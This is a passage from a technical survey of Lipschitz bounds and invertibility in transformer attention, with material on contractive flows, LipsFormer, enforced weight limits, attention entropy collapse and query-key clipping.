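which converges when $J_f$ has norm below 1. Behrmann and colleagues estimated the traces with random vectors instead of computing the full Jacobian. They found that 5 to 10 terms kept the bias below 0.001 bits per dimension, although using five terms made computation about four times slower.

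### When the branch is not a contraction

A residual layer $x+f(x)$ can be invertible even if its branch $f$ is not a contraction. With $f(x)=2x$, the layer outputs $3x$, which is invertible. The function $x^3$ has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet $x+x^3$ takes every real value exactly once. But a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not guarantee invertibility, since $f(x)=-x$ makes the layer output zero for every input. Behrmann and colleagues found that residual networks without a Lipschitz limit were invertible after training on MNIST, but not after training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

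The lack of a finite Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't prove that a dot-product attention layer is non-invertible, but some such layers are. Suppose the tokens are single numbers, the score weight is −1, the value weight is 1, and the layer outputs $x+f(x)/2$. The inputs $(0,10,-10)$ and $(5,10,-10)$ both produce $(0,5,-5)$ to 20 decimal places. In the first input, the first token averages all three tokens and gets 0, so its output is 0. In the second, the first token puts nearly all its weight on −10, so its output is $5-5=0$.

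The two outputs are not exactly equal, but some pair of inputs must give exactly the same output. The layer's Jacobian determinant is 1.5 when all tokens are zero and about −24 at $(0,10,-10)$. A one-to-one differentiable map on the whole space cannot have a Jacobian determinant that is positive at one input and negative at another.

Kim and colleagues tested invertibility numerically on attention layers with eight heads, random weights and 64 tokens of width 64. They set one token to zero and drew the others at random, following the construction in their proof that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. They computed $x+cf(x)$ for $c=0.5$, 0.7 and 0.9, tried to recover the inputs by fixed-point iteration, and recorded the largest error in a batch of 128.

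With L2 attention, the iteration recovered the inputs when $c$ was small enough. It failed with dot-product attention, including with trained weights. The L2 layers were not divided by their Lipschitz bound, so success at these inputs doesn't guarantee success at others.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the dot-product layer is not invertible in practice, but the failure of one inversion method does not establish this. At the earlier tokens 0, 10 and −10, now with a score weight of 1, the Jacobian of the layer $x+f(x)/2$ has a determinant of about 78, so the layer is invertible near this input. But every step of the iteration multiplies a small error in the first token by about −33. Newton's method, which uses the Jacobian, would recover the input from a close enough starting point. Some of the random layers in the experiment may well have been non-invertible, but the test could not distinguish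 them from invertible layers on which the iteration fails.

### Building a contractive attention layer

Dividing attention by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant brings the constant down to at most 1, and a further factor $c<1$ makes it a contraction:

$$\tilde f(X)=c\,\frac{F(X)}{L}.$$

Here $F$ is tied L2 attention with several heads, and $L$ is the bound that Kim and colleagues proved for it. They call the divided version contractive L2 attention. The bound can be in the Euclidean or the maximum norm, because Banach's theorem applies in both.

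The same division would work for dot-product attention on bounded tokens, but in the earlier comparison with 100 normalized tokens, the divisor would have to be at least 3,800 instead of 115. The iteration would also have to stay inside the region where the bound holds.

A complete transformer block is invertible only if its other parts are too. The feed-forward branch needs its own Lipschitz bound, which Behrmann and colleagues impose by rescaling any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds $c$. They estimate the norm by power iteration, which can underestimate it, so they checked the exact norms after training.

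Applying LayerNorm after the residual addition does not affect whether the branch is a contraction, but it removes the mean of each token's entries, so the layer cannot be inverted. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing it with ActNorm, which scales and shifts each entry by learned constants. If LayerNorm is inside the residual branch, the branch must also be divided by LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant. With unit gains and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, this would shrink the branch by a further factor of 316.

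Dropout, as Kim and colleagues define it, sets random entries to zero during training and, at test time, multiplies all entries by the probability of keeping an entry. Neither operation can increase distances. Many current implementations instead enlarge the surviving entries during training. At a dropout rate of 0.1, they multiply these entries by 1.11, which would raise a branch constant of 0.95 to about 1.06. Inverting the layer during training would require including this factor in the divisor and reusing the same dropout pattern.

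### How a loose bound weakens the layer

If the bound is higher than the true constant, the division shrinks the branch more than invertibility requires. In the earlier example with 65 tokens, the L2 Jacobian had a Euclidean norm of about 5, while the bound was 83. Dividing by 83 leaves a norm of about 0.06 at that input.

Dividing L2 attention by its Euclidean Lipschitz bound weakens its response to input changes, and the effect grows with sequence length. Suppose all tokens are identical and move together, and $A$ and $W_V$ are identity matrices. Before the division, the output moves as far as the input. After it, the output moves 1.2% as far with 65 tokens, 0.17% with 1,025 and 0.009% with 100,001.

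Training cannot undo this by enlarging the value or output matrices, because their norms also appear in the divisor. If the divisor uses the actual sequence length, the layer also responds more weakly to longer sequences, even when the additional tokens receive no attention. In the maximum norm, a masked layer could reduce the loss by dividing each output by the bound for the tokens visible to that output, because this norm limits each output separately.

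Kim and colleagues chose the maximum-norm bound for their language models because they considered it tighter. It grows more slowly with sequence length than the Euclidean bound, but it multiplies the largest row sums of the weight matrices, which can be far larger than their spectral norms. For independent random weights in a layer of their size, with width 512, eight heads and 288 tokens, the maximum-norm bound is several hundred times the Euclidean one. Contraction in either norm is enough for invertibility, so using the Euclidean bound would allow a much stronger residual branch for such weights. Trained weights could give a different ratio.

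In the Penn Treebank test with tuned learning-rate schedules, the contractive model made noticeably worse predictions than the undivided, tied L2 model with the same number of layers, but adding layers brought it to a similar level. Kim and colleagues again give only training curves, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also found it slightly better to let gradients pass through the divisor than to treat it as a constant.

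Behrmann and colleagues' results with image networks suggest that the contraction requirement need not increase classification error much by itself. The table gives the percentage of test images classified incorrectly, where $c$ is the limit on each convolution's Lipschitz constant.

| Data | No limit | $c=0.9$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.69 | 6.78 | 6.93 | 8.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.97 | 24.58 | 25.99 | 29.45 |

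At $c=0.9$ the loss was only 0.09 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. The method rescales each convolution by its estimated norm, without a factor such as $\sqrt n\log n$. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a loose attention bound may plausibly explain the language model's larger loss.

### Attention in contractive flows

Kim and colleagues left generative flows to later work. *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz-constrained Self-Attention* (Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri, 2021) added attention to invertible residual networks, Residual Flows and invertible DenseNets. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) had improved invertible residual networks as generative models by using an unbiased estimate of the determinant. The next table gives bits per dimension, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one pixel value, so lower is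 better.

| Flow | CIFAR-10, no attention | CIFAR-10, L2 attention | ImageNet32, no attention | ImageNet32, L2 attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible residual network | 3.45 | 3.40 | – | – |
| Residual Flow | 3.28 | 3.34 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| Invertible DenseNet | 3.25 | 3.14 | 3.98 | 3.75 |

L2 attention improved every pair in the table except Residual Flow on CIFAR-10. Replacing L2 attention there with LipschitzNorm, the rescaled dot-product attention of Dasoulas and colleagues, lowered the figure to 3.05. On MNIST, however, LipschitzNorm scored 1.14, worse than both L2 attention (0.90) and no attention (0.97). DenseFlow, a competing model, did better than all of these, with 2.98 on CIFAR-10 and 3.63 on ImageNet32.

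The formulas in the paper do not fully guarantee invertibility. Its Euclidean bound contains $\|W_Q\|_2$, but the proof by Kim and colleagues gives $\|W_Q\|_2^2$. The mistake comes from the statement of their multi-head theorem, which also omits the square. Without the square, the divisor is smaller than the proved bound when $\|W_Q\|_2 > 1$. Kim and colleagues' language models are unaffected because they used the maximum norm.

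Mukherjee and colleagues also insert $X+\gamma F(X)/L$ between the convolutions of a residual branch, where $\gamma$ is learned and starts at zero. Even with a correct $L$, this step can have a Lipschitz constant of $1+|\gamma|$, so the branch is then a contraction only if the convolutions shrink distances enough to compensate.

In a test on noisy MNIST images with ordinary dot-product attention, the reported bits per dimension jumped between about −15,000 and 36,000 as the noise varied. With L2 attention, the values rose steadily with the noise. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the jumps to incorrect probabilities. The series used to compute the determinant requires the Jacobian's eigenvalues to be small, which ordinary attention does not ensure.

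### Layers that are invertible by construction

Other flows avoid the Lipschitz condition by restricting which parts of the input can affect each other. A coupling layer, which *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems* (2020) describes in its simplest form, splits the input into two parts and changes only one of them:

$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=x_2+g(x_1).$$

The inverse is $x_1=y_1$ and $x_2=y_2-g(y_1)$. Computing it doesn't require inverting $g$, so $g$ can be any function, including dot-product attention with a large Lipschitz constant. A second layer can then change the part that the first left unchanged. RevNets, early reversible networks covered in the review *Normalizing Flows* (2019), use this pattern to save memory during training by recomputing a layer's input from its output instead of storing it. In a transformer, attention could update one half of each token's entries and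 a feed-forward network the other half.

The inverse is exact in algebra but may be inaccurate on a computer. An error in $y_1$ passes through $g$, so at an input where attention amplifies changes by a factor of 3,800, a rounding error of 0.001 can become an error of 3.8 in $x_2$. A contractive residual layer has a proven limit on this amplification.

Several flows put attention in layers of this kind. *Generative Flows with Invertible Attentions* (2021) uses a checkerboard mask to make dot-product attention invertible. *α-Graph* (2026) places attention inside coupling layers for graph data and alternates which features each layer changes.

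Autoregressive flows put the entries of the input in a fixed order and transform each one using only the entries before it. *STARFlow* (2025) writes the two directions as

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i(x_{<i})}{\sigma_i(x_{<i})},\qquad x_i=\mu_i(x_{<i})+\sigma_i(x_{<i})\,z_i,$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all earlier entries. A transformer with a causal mask computes the shift $\mu_i$ and the positive scale $\sigma_i$. To invert the layer, one recovers $x_1$ first, uses it to compute $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$, and continues through the sequence. The Jacobian is triangular, so the log-determinant is just $-\sum_i\ln\sigma_i$. The model can compute all the $z_i$ in parallel, but creating an image requires one step after another, while fixed-point iteration updates all entries at once.

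The recent revival of flows uses this design. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 because of the success of diffusion and transformer-based generators, and TARFlow, from a team at Apple, renewed it. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TARFlow, which stacks autoregressive transformer blocks and reverses the order of image patches from one block to the next. *STARFlow* extends the approach to high-resolution images, and *Flowing Backwards* (2025) builds on it for images of 256 by 256 pixels. JetFormer, from the same period as TARFlow, combines a coupling flow with an autoregressive transformer. All of these designs are invertible without requiring attention to be Lipschitz.

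### Continuous-depth models

A residual layer $x+hf(x)$ resembles one small step of the differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,t).$$

A continuous-depth model, or neural ODE, computes its output by solving a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x, t)$ from the input over a fixed time $T$. If $f$ is continuous in time and Lipschitz in $x$ with the same finite constant $K$ at all times, there is exactly one solution from every starting point, so solving the equation backwards in time inverts the model. $K$ need not be below 1. Both the model and its inverse have a Lipschitz constant of at most $e^{KT}$.

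Without a Lipschitz condition, solutions of a differential equation can fail to exist or to be unique. The solution of $dx/dt=x^2$ that starts at 1 reaches infinity at time 1. Both $x=0$ and $x=t^2/4$ solve $dx/dt=\sqrt{|x|}$ starting from zero. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest L2 attention for neural ODEs.

For dot-product attention alone with fixed weights, however, solutions exist and are unique even without a global Lipschitz constant. Each output is an average of values, so no token can move faster than $\|W_V\|_2$ times the largest token norm. Token norms therefore grow at most exponentially and remain finite in finite time. Attention is also Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, which makes the solutions unique. The continuous version is therefore invertible even with a score weight of −1, where the single residual step above was not.

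A computer still has to solve the equation in discrete steps of size $h$, and the contraction argument guarantees that a step is invertible only when $h$ times the Lipschitz constant is below 1. In a region where the constant is 3,800, the guarantee requires more than 3,800 steps per unit of time.

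## Deep stacks: how bounds compound and what they do for training

A transformer sends its input through many residual layers in succession, and the Lipschitz bound grows with each one. If every residual branch $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, each step $x+f(x)$ has a constant of at most $1+L$, and $N$ steps in succession have a constant of at most

$$(1+L)^N.$$

Most transformer layers contain two branches, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network, so twelve branches make six layers. A 12-layer model such as BERT has 24 branches.

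| Branch constant $L$ | Bound after 12 branches | Bound after 24 branches | 12 branches, each multiplied by 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 17 million | 2.6 |
| 10 | $3\times10^{12}$ | $10^{25}$ | 1,440 |

A residual branch with a Lipschitz constant just below 1 makes its layer invertible, but the bound for the whole stack can still nearly double with every branch. Multiplying each of the $N$ branches by $1/N$ changes the bound to $(1+L/N)^N$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of each branch before scaling. This bound stays below $e^L$ at any depth, but it can still be very large if $L$ is large.

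### How far the bound can be from the truth

Brau and colleagues describe the product of layer constants as an estimate that is easy to compute but typically far too pessimistic. In a residual network, one reason is that a branch can partly cancel its input. With $f(x)=-x/2$, each step $x+f(x)$ halves $x$, so 12 steps have a Lipschitz constant of 1/4,096. The product bound uses $1+1/2$ for each step, which gives $1.5^{12}$, or about 130.

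Another reason is that attention is steep mainly near ties, so the steep slopes of two consecutive layers multiply only when an input near a tie in the first layer is also near a tie in the second.

The Lipschitz constant of a deep stack can equal the product of its layers' constants. Suppose a token $x$ attends to two fixed tokens at 1 and −1, with a score weight of 10. The attention output is $\tanh(10x)$, so the residual step maps $x$ to $x+\tanh(10x)$, which has its maximum slope of 11 at zero. Since the step maps zero to zero, 12 such steps have a slope of exactly $11^{12}$ there, which matches the product bound. An input of 0 stays at 0, while an input of $10^{-12}$ ends up at about 1.27.

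The Lipschitz constant of three trillion is exact here, but it describes the stack only on a tiny interval of inputs. At $x=1$, nearly all the attention is on one token, and the slope of the whole stack differs from 1 by less than a ten-millionth. Each branch outputs a number between −1 and 1, so 12 branches can add at most 24 to the distance between any two inputs.

### What the constant has to do with training

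Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian, from the last layer to the first. The bound $(1+L)^N$ therefore also limits how much the gradient can grow.

*LipsFormer* assumes that a network trains stably if its output is Lipschitz in both its inputs and its weights. The gradient with respect to a weight matrix is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, so being Lipschitz in the weights also requires each layer's input to stay bounded.

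A small Lipschitz constant rules out exploding gradients between layers, but stable training also depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. For a loss of $hw^2/2$ in a single weight $w$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, so training diverges when $\eta h$ exceeds 2. A Lipschitz constant with respect to the input does not determine the curvature $h$, which is a second derivative with respect to the weight. Many training runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a small value, to avoid large steps while the network is changing fast.

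Qi and colleagues report that unstable training often coincides with a rapid rise in the network's Lipschitz constant, which shows up as a rise in the largest eigenvalues of its weight matrices. The causation could run in either direction, because diverging weights also raise the constant.

### Depth at a fixed learning rate

Kim and colleagues tested whether L2 attention helps deeper models train. They again trained models to predict characters in the Penn Treebank, but with a fixed learning rate instead of warmup and decay. The table gives the best test negative log-likelihood reached during training (lower is better).

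| Layers | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product attention | 1.061 | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.025 | – | – | – |
| Tied L2 attention | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.024 | 1.019 | 1.008 | 1.027 | 1.034 |
| Contractive L2 attention | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.079 | 1.072 | 1.060 | 1.029 | 1.031 |

The dot-product models failed to train with more than 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained with 18 layers, the most that fit on one GPU. The extra depth improved accuracy little, as the best L2 model beat the best dot-product model by only 0.009. Such a small difference is unreliable because the best results were chosen by test score.

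The results support using L2 attention to stabilize training, but they don't show that the stability comes from a small Lipschitz bound. Each contractive branch has a constant below 1, so adding it to its input gives a factor below 2, and 18 such branches allow a factor of up to $2^{18} = 262{,}144$, leaving aside the feed-forward branches. For undivided L2 attention with one head, 288 characters and weight matrices of norm 1, the maximum-norm bound gives about $10^{21}$ over the same 18 branches. Both versions trained to the same depth despite this difference in their bounds.

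Kim and colleagues also fed trained one-layer models the inputs from their invertibility test, with one token at zero and the others random. The outputs spanned about the same range as the inputs with L2 attention, but a much wider range with dot-product attention. They attribute the wider range to the large Jacobian at these inputs and link it to unstable training. But each head outputs a weighted average of values, so the value and output matrices limit the output's size however large the Jacobian is. The wider range must partly reflect larger weights or more selective attention.

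### LipsFormer as a whole network

The 2023 design LipsFormer replaces every part of a vision transformer that its authors considered a threat to Lipschitz continuity. Besides scaled cosine attention, it uses three other changes:

- CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries but does not divide by their standard deviation, so it avoids the steep slope of LayerNorm. At the start of training, its Lipschitz constant is $d/(d-1)$, which is almost 1.
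- Each residual step becomes $x+\alpha f(x)$, where $\alpha$ is a learned vector that starts at a small value such as 0.1 or 0.2.
- Spectral initialization divides each convolution and feed-forward matrix by its largest singular value, so that these layers start with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

During training, the network also skips branches at random (DropPath). *LipsFormer* proves that if $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of residual branches, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $e^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest branch constant.

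The experiments used ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.28 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. Unlike the transformers it was compared with, LipsFormer trained without warmup. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after 300 epochs (passes through the training images).

| Underlying design | Original | LipsFormer version |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, tiny | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| CSwin, tiny | 82.7 | 83.5 |
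| CSwin, small | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| CSwin, base | 84.2 | 84.6 |

The accuracy gains may have little to do with Lipschitz continuity. LipsFormer also adds convolutions to every block, and removing them lowered the tiny CSwin version's accuracy from 81.6% to 80.7% in 100-epoch runs. That loss is about as large as the version's gain over the original CSwin in longer runs.

Adding five epochs of warmup did not improve accuracy, which was 81.2% with warmup and 81.6% without it. Training diverged when dot-product attention replaced cosine attention, but not when L2 attention did. The loss also failed to converge with LayerNorm, and the network diverged when $\alpha$ started at 0.4 instead of 0.1 to 0.3.

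These tests change one part of a network whose other parts were designed around it, so neither shows that ordinary transformers, which use both dot-product attention and LayerNorm, would fail. CenterNorm does not limit the length of a token, so dot-product attention was tested without the limit that LayerNorm normally provides. The LayerNorm test normalized after the residual addition, which *LipsFormer* describes as less stable than normalizing before the branch.

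The bound also seems to matter less than the design suggests. Networks with standard Xavier initialization, which does not start every matrix at norm 1, reached the same 81.6% as those with spectral initialization. The tiny CSwin version has 25 blocks with three branches each. Even if all 75 branches had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the starting value $\alpha=0.2$ would give a bound of $1.2^{75}$, or about 870,000, while the theorem's choice of $\alpha=1/75$ would give less than 3.

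The attention branches also have bounds much larger than 1, because the small constant $\epsilon$ in the cosine denominator contributes a factor of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, that factor is 1,000, and $e^{1000}$ is about $10^{434}$.

### Limiting the weights throughout training

LipsFormer does not constrain its weights after initialization, so its Lipschitz bound can grow during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (also titled *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the weights within a fixed limit after every training step. They measured a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, the square root of its mean squared entry, and a sequence by the RMS size of its largest token. For a square weight matrix, the corresponding norm is the spectral norm.

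The optimizer determines how easy it is to enforce such a limit. Weight decay, a standard technique, multiplies a matrix by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Muon, a recent optimizer, turns each weight update into a matrix whose singular values are nearly equal and whose norm is at most $\eta$. A matrix of norm $w$ therefore has a norm of at most

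$$w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$$

after one step. If $w$ is at most $1/\lambda$, so is this expression, which means that weight decay keeps the norm below $1/\lambda$ for good. AdamW, the usual optimizer, does not control the spectral norm of its updates and so gives no such guarantee.

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting weights. Spectral normalization rescales the whole matrix, so it also shrinks the small singular values. Their spectral soft cap shrinks mainly the large ones. It replaces every singular value $s$ with $s-\alpha s^3$, then applies $s+\alpha s^3$ to the result, where $\alpha$ here is the strength of the cap. This takes only matrix products, because $W-\alpha WW^\top W$ has singular values $s-\alpha s^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37 and one of 1 to 0.97, while 0.1 hardly changes. They choose $\alpha$ at each step so that the cap just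 cancels the largest growth a Muon update could cause.

In experiments with about 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, models trained with Muon reached the same loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than those trained with AdamW when both used weight decay or spectral normalization. For two image classifiers with 45% accuracy, the bound was 15.2 with Muon and the soft cap, and about 7,619 with AdamW and weight decay. These two models differ in both optimizer and constraint, so the gap does not measure the effect of Muon alone.

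### Attention scaling and the Shakespeare model

The transformers have no normalization layers. Following earlier work by Large and colleagues, each residual step is the weighted average

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N f(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of branches. If $f$ has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole step, and depth no longer raises the bound.

For attention to meet this condition, Newhouse and colleagues divide the dot products by the head size $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$. A query and a key of RMS size 1 have length $\sqrt k$, so their dot product can reach $k$, and the new scaling keeps the score between −1 and 1. As a function of its queries $q$, keys $\kappa$ and values $v$, attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

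$$\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|\kappa\|)\big),$$

where the norms are the RMS sizes of the largest vectors. Since a change in a token affects all three inputs, they also multiply the output by 1/3.

With scores limited to this range, attention cannot be very selective. No token in a sequence of 100 can receive more than about 7% of a query's attention, the same limit as in cosine attention at a score scale of 1. Larger weight norms relax this limit but raise the Lipschitz bound.

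Their three-layer transformer, with 2 million parameters, learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. With a proven Lipschitz constant below 2, it predicted 60% of characters correctly and reached a validation loss of 1.29. A public baseline with twice as many layers reached 1.47, although it used AdamW and may not have been well tuned. The best model in the search had a loss of 1.20 and a Lipschitz bound of about 6.

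This is good evidence that a small transformer can learn a simple task under a tight bound. Training needed a limit of about 2 on the weight norms instead of 1, and a learning rate that halved with each residual layer back from the output. Newhouse and colleagues say they don't know why the learning rate change was necessary.

### The 145-million-parameter models

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text, starting from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Accuracy in the next table is the percentage of next tokens the model predicted correctly. The last column gives the largest activation, or intermediate value, in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

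| Model | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Lipschitz bound | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms up to 1, spectral normalization | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 5.05 | 10 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, hard cap | 0.7 billion | 34.8 | 3.81 | $10^{105}$ | 71 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 3.57 | $10^{110}$ | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16, spectral normalization | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 3.28 | $10^{264}$ | 160 |
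| LipsFormer, retrained on this task | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 4.13 | $10^{130}$ | 61 |
| Speedrun baseline | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 3.28 | none | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 is far worse than the baseline. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline's loss of 3.28. Matching the baseline's accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text.

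Most of the bound of 10 comes from a factor of 8 that scales the final logits. The rest of the network contributes little because all its weight norms are close to 1, no activation has an RMS above 1, and each residual step has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

The jump to $10^{264}$ follows from how the attention bound depends on the size of the activations. Without normalization, Newhouse and colleagues have to allow for the largest activations that the weights could produce. If every weight norm is 16, one attention branch and one feed-forward branch together can enlarge the activations about 47 times, so the limit after $l$ layers is $47^l$. The attention bound contains the square of this limit. Over 12 layers, the squares alone multiply to

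$$47^{2(0+1+\cdots+11)}=47^{132}\approx10^{221}.$$

The weight norms in the branches contribute another factor of about $10^{53}$, bringing the total to $10^{274}$, close to the reported figure. The same calculation with norms of 8 gives $10^{137}$, and the paper reports $10^{134}$ for spectral normalization at that limit. The exponent grows with the square of the depth, so the bound grows much faster than $(1+L)^N$ with a fixed $L$.

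The largest activation entry observed was 160, while the bound allows activations of more than $10^{18}$ by the last layer. Newhouse and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the bound is loose, but small activations do not show that the network's slope is small. Measuring the slope would require the Jacobian of the whole network.

Without layer normalization, training diverged when the models had the residual and attention changes but no limit on the weights. With the limit, the same architecture trained stably without layer normalization, query-key normalization or a cap on the final scores. This was true of models with bounds of 10 and $10^{264}$, so limiting the weights was enough to keep training stable even when the bound was too large to be a useful guarantee.

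The LipsFormer figure needs some caution. LipsFormer's official code sets $\epsilon=0$, which rules out a finite bound, so Newhouse and colleagues used $10^{-6}$. They also used the head size, 128, in place of the sequence length in the attention formula. LipsFormer reached only 22.7% accuracy here with its original optimizer, AdamW, and did better with Muon.

### Attention entropy collapse

Another line of work tries to stop attention from becoming too concentrated, without seeking a Lipschitz bound. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the entropy of the attention weights during training. For one query with weights $p_j$, this is

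$$-\sum_j p_j\log p_j .$$

Attention entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when all $n$ tokens share it equally. "Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse" (Zhai et al., 2023) reports that in vision, translation and speech models, very low entropy, which it calls entropy collapse, tends to occur together with an oscillating or diverging loss. In one experiment, doubling the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer made its attention entropy fall to near zero and its training diverge.

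They also proved a lower bound on the entropy. Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of the product of the query and key matrices times the spectral norm of $XX^\top$. The entropy is lowest when one score exceeds all the others by $\sigma\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$. For 100 tokens, the bound is 4.6 at $\sigma=1$, almost the maximum possible entropy, and falls to 2.5 at $\sigma=5$ and 0.05 at $\sigma=10$.

This bound shows why growing weights can lead to collapse, but it does little to rule out collapse at realistic sizes. For 100 tokens of squared length 768, the norm of $XX^\top$ is at least 768, so $\sigma$ can reach about 10 even when the product of the query and key matrices has a norm of only 0.013.

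To test whether sharper attention causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all the attention scores in a vision transformer by 10 partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup, attention entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. The largest curvature of the loss rose above the level at which gradient steps diverge. When they did it at epoch 50 instead, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although its final accuracy was lower.

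The experiment shows that a sudden increase in the score scale can destabilize training. Because this increase changes the scores and the entropy together, the experiment cannot show that low entropy itself is the cause. Zhai and colleagues say the causal link remains unclear.

Low attention entropy does not imply high sensitivity to the input, because concentrated weights bring the softmax Jacobian close to zero. Still, Zhai and colleagues found that entropy collapse tends to come with large gradients. A high score scale could explain both the low entropy and the large gradients, because it concentrates the weights of most queries and makes the softmax much steeper for the few whose top scores are nearly tied.

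### Spectral reparameterization

Their remedy, which they call σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat W=\frac{\gamma}{\|W\|_2}\,W,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of the new matrix is then $|\gamma|$. Because nothing limits $\gamma$, the method gives no Lipschitz bound. It changes how fast the norm can grow.

When the gradient has little noise, Adam, another common optimizer, changes every entry of a matrix by about the learning rate. A $w\times w$ matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a spectral norm of at least $\sqrt w$. For $w=1{,}024$, the update therefore has a norm of at least 32 times the learning rate. With the reparameterization, the matrix's norm depends on the single number $\gamma$, which changes by only about the learning rate.

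In image classification, an ordinary vision transformer diverged under seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With spectral reparameterization and no normalization before the branches, it converged under all eight and averaged 81.4% accuracy.

Spectral normalization without the learned $\gamma$ also trained stably, but reached only 69.8% accuracy after 250 epochs, compared with 81.9% for the reparameterized model. Fixing every norm at 1 would support a tighter Lipschitz bound, but here it lowered accuracy by 12 points. Letting the norms grow recovered the performance at the expense of the guarantee, as it did in the models of Newhouse and colleagues.

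The clearest test of depth is in machine translation. Zhai and colleagues trained each model three times. Each model had the same number of layers in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, as in the decoder, which writes the translation. DeepNorm is an earlier method that rescales the residual connections according to depth. The table shows how many runs failed.

| Model | 6 + 6 layers | 18 + 18 | 50 + 50 | 100 + 100 |
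|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each branch | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with spectral reparameterization | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepNorm | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepNorm, with spectral reparameterization | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Reparameterization made deeper models trainable, but at 100 layers it worked only together with DeepNorm. It also slightly lowered translation quality. At 50 layers, adding it to DeepNorm reduced the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 29.2 to 28.3. The deeper models were no better than those with 18 layers, so stability alone again did not make depth useful.

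### Query-key normalization in training

Query-key normalization rescales the queries and keys, which keeps the scores from growing with the weights. If doubling the query matrix leaves the output unchanged, the gradient at the doubled matrix is half as large, so the weights change direction more slowly as they grow. However, many designs add learned gains after the normalization, and these can still increase the scores.

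There is less direct evidence that query-key normalization stabilizes training than its wide use suggests. Newhouse and colleagues list it among the standard responses to exploding attention scores at large scale, citing a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Their own unconstrained model diverged without it, but they had also removed layer normalization and a cap on the final scores, so the divergence cannot be attributed to the missing query-key normalization.

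*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studies attention collapse in low-precision training and uses query-key normalization as an emergency measure. Its method, QK-Guard, monitors a run, turns on the normalization when a measured value crosses a threshold, and leaves it on for the rest of training. QK-Guard checks the value only at scheduled evaluations, so it can react late. In one 350-million-parameter run, it turned on the normalization at step 700, and the first reading above the threshold was already 278.

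### Clipping query and key weights

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025), a trillion-parameter language model, used a different method, QK-Clip, which its developers combined with Muon under the name MuonClip. When a head's largest score $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip shrinks the head's query and key matrices so that its scores are multiplied by $\tau/S$. Kimi K2's threshold was 100, according to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026). With that threshold, a head with a largest score of 400 would have its scores divided by 4, for example by halving both matrices.

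*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a later language model, uses the clipping method to control score growth under Muon. Several heads in that model can share key weights, and in preliminary experiments clipping reduced these shared weights so often that they shrank towards zero faster than training could restore them. The revised rule divides the reduction unevenly between queries and keys. It leaves the shared key that carries position information unchanged and applies the full reduction to the matching part of the query.

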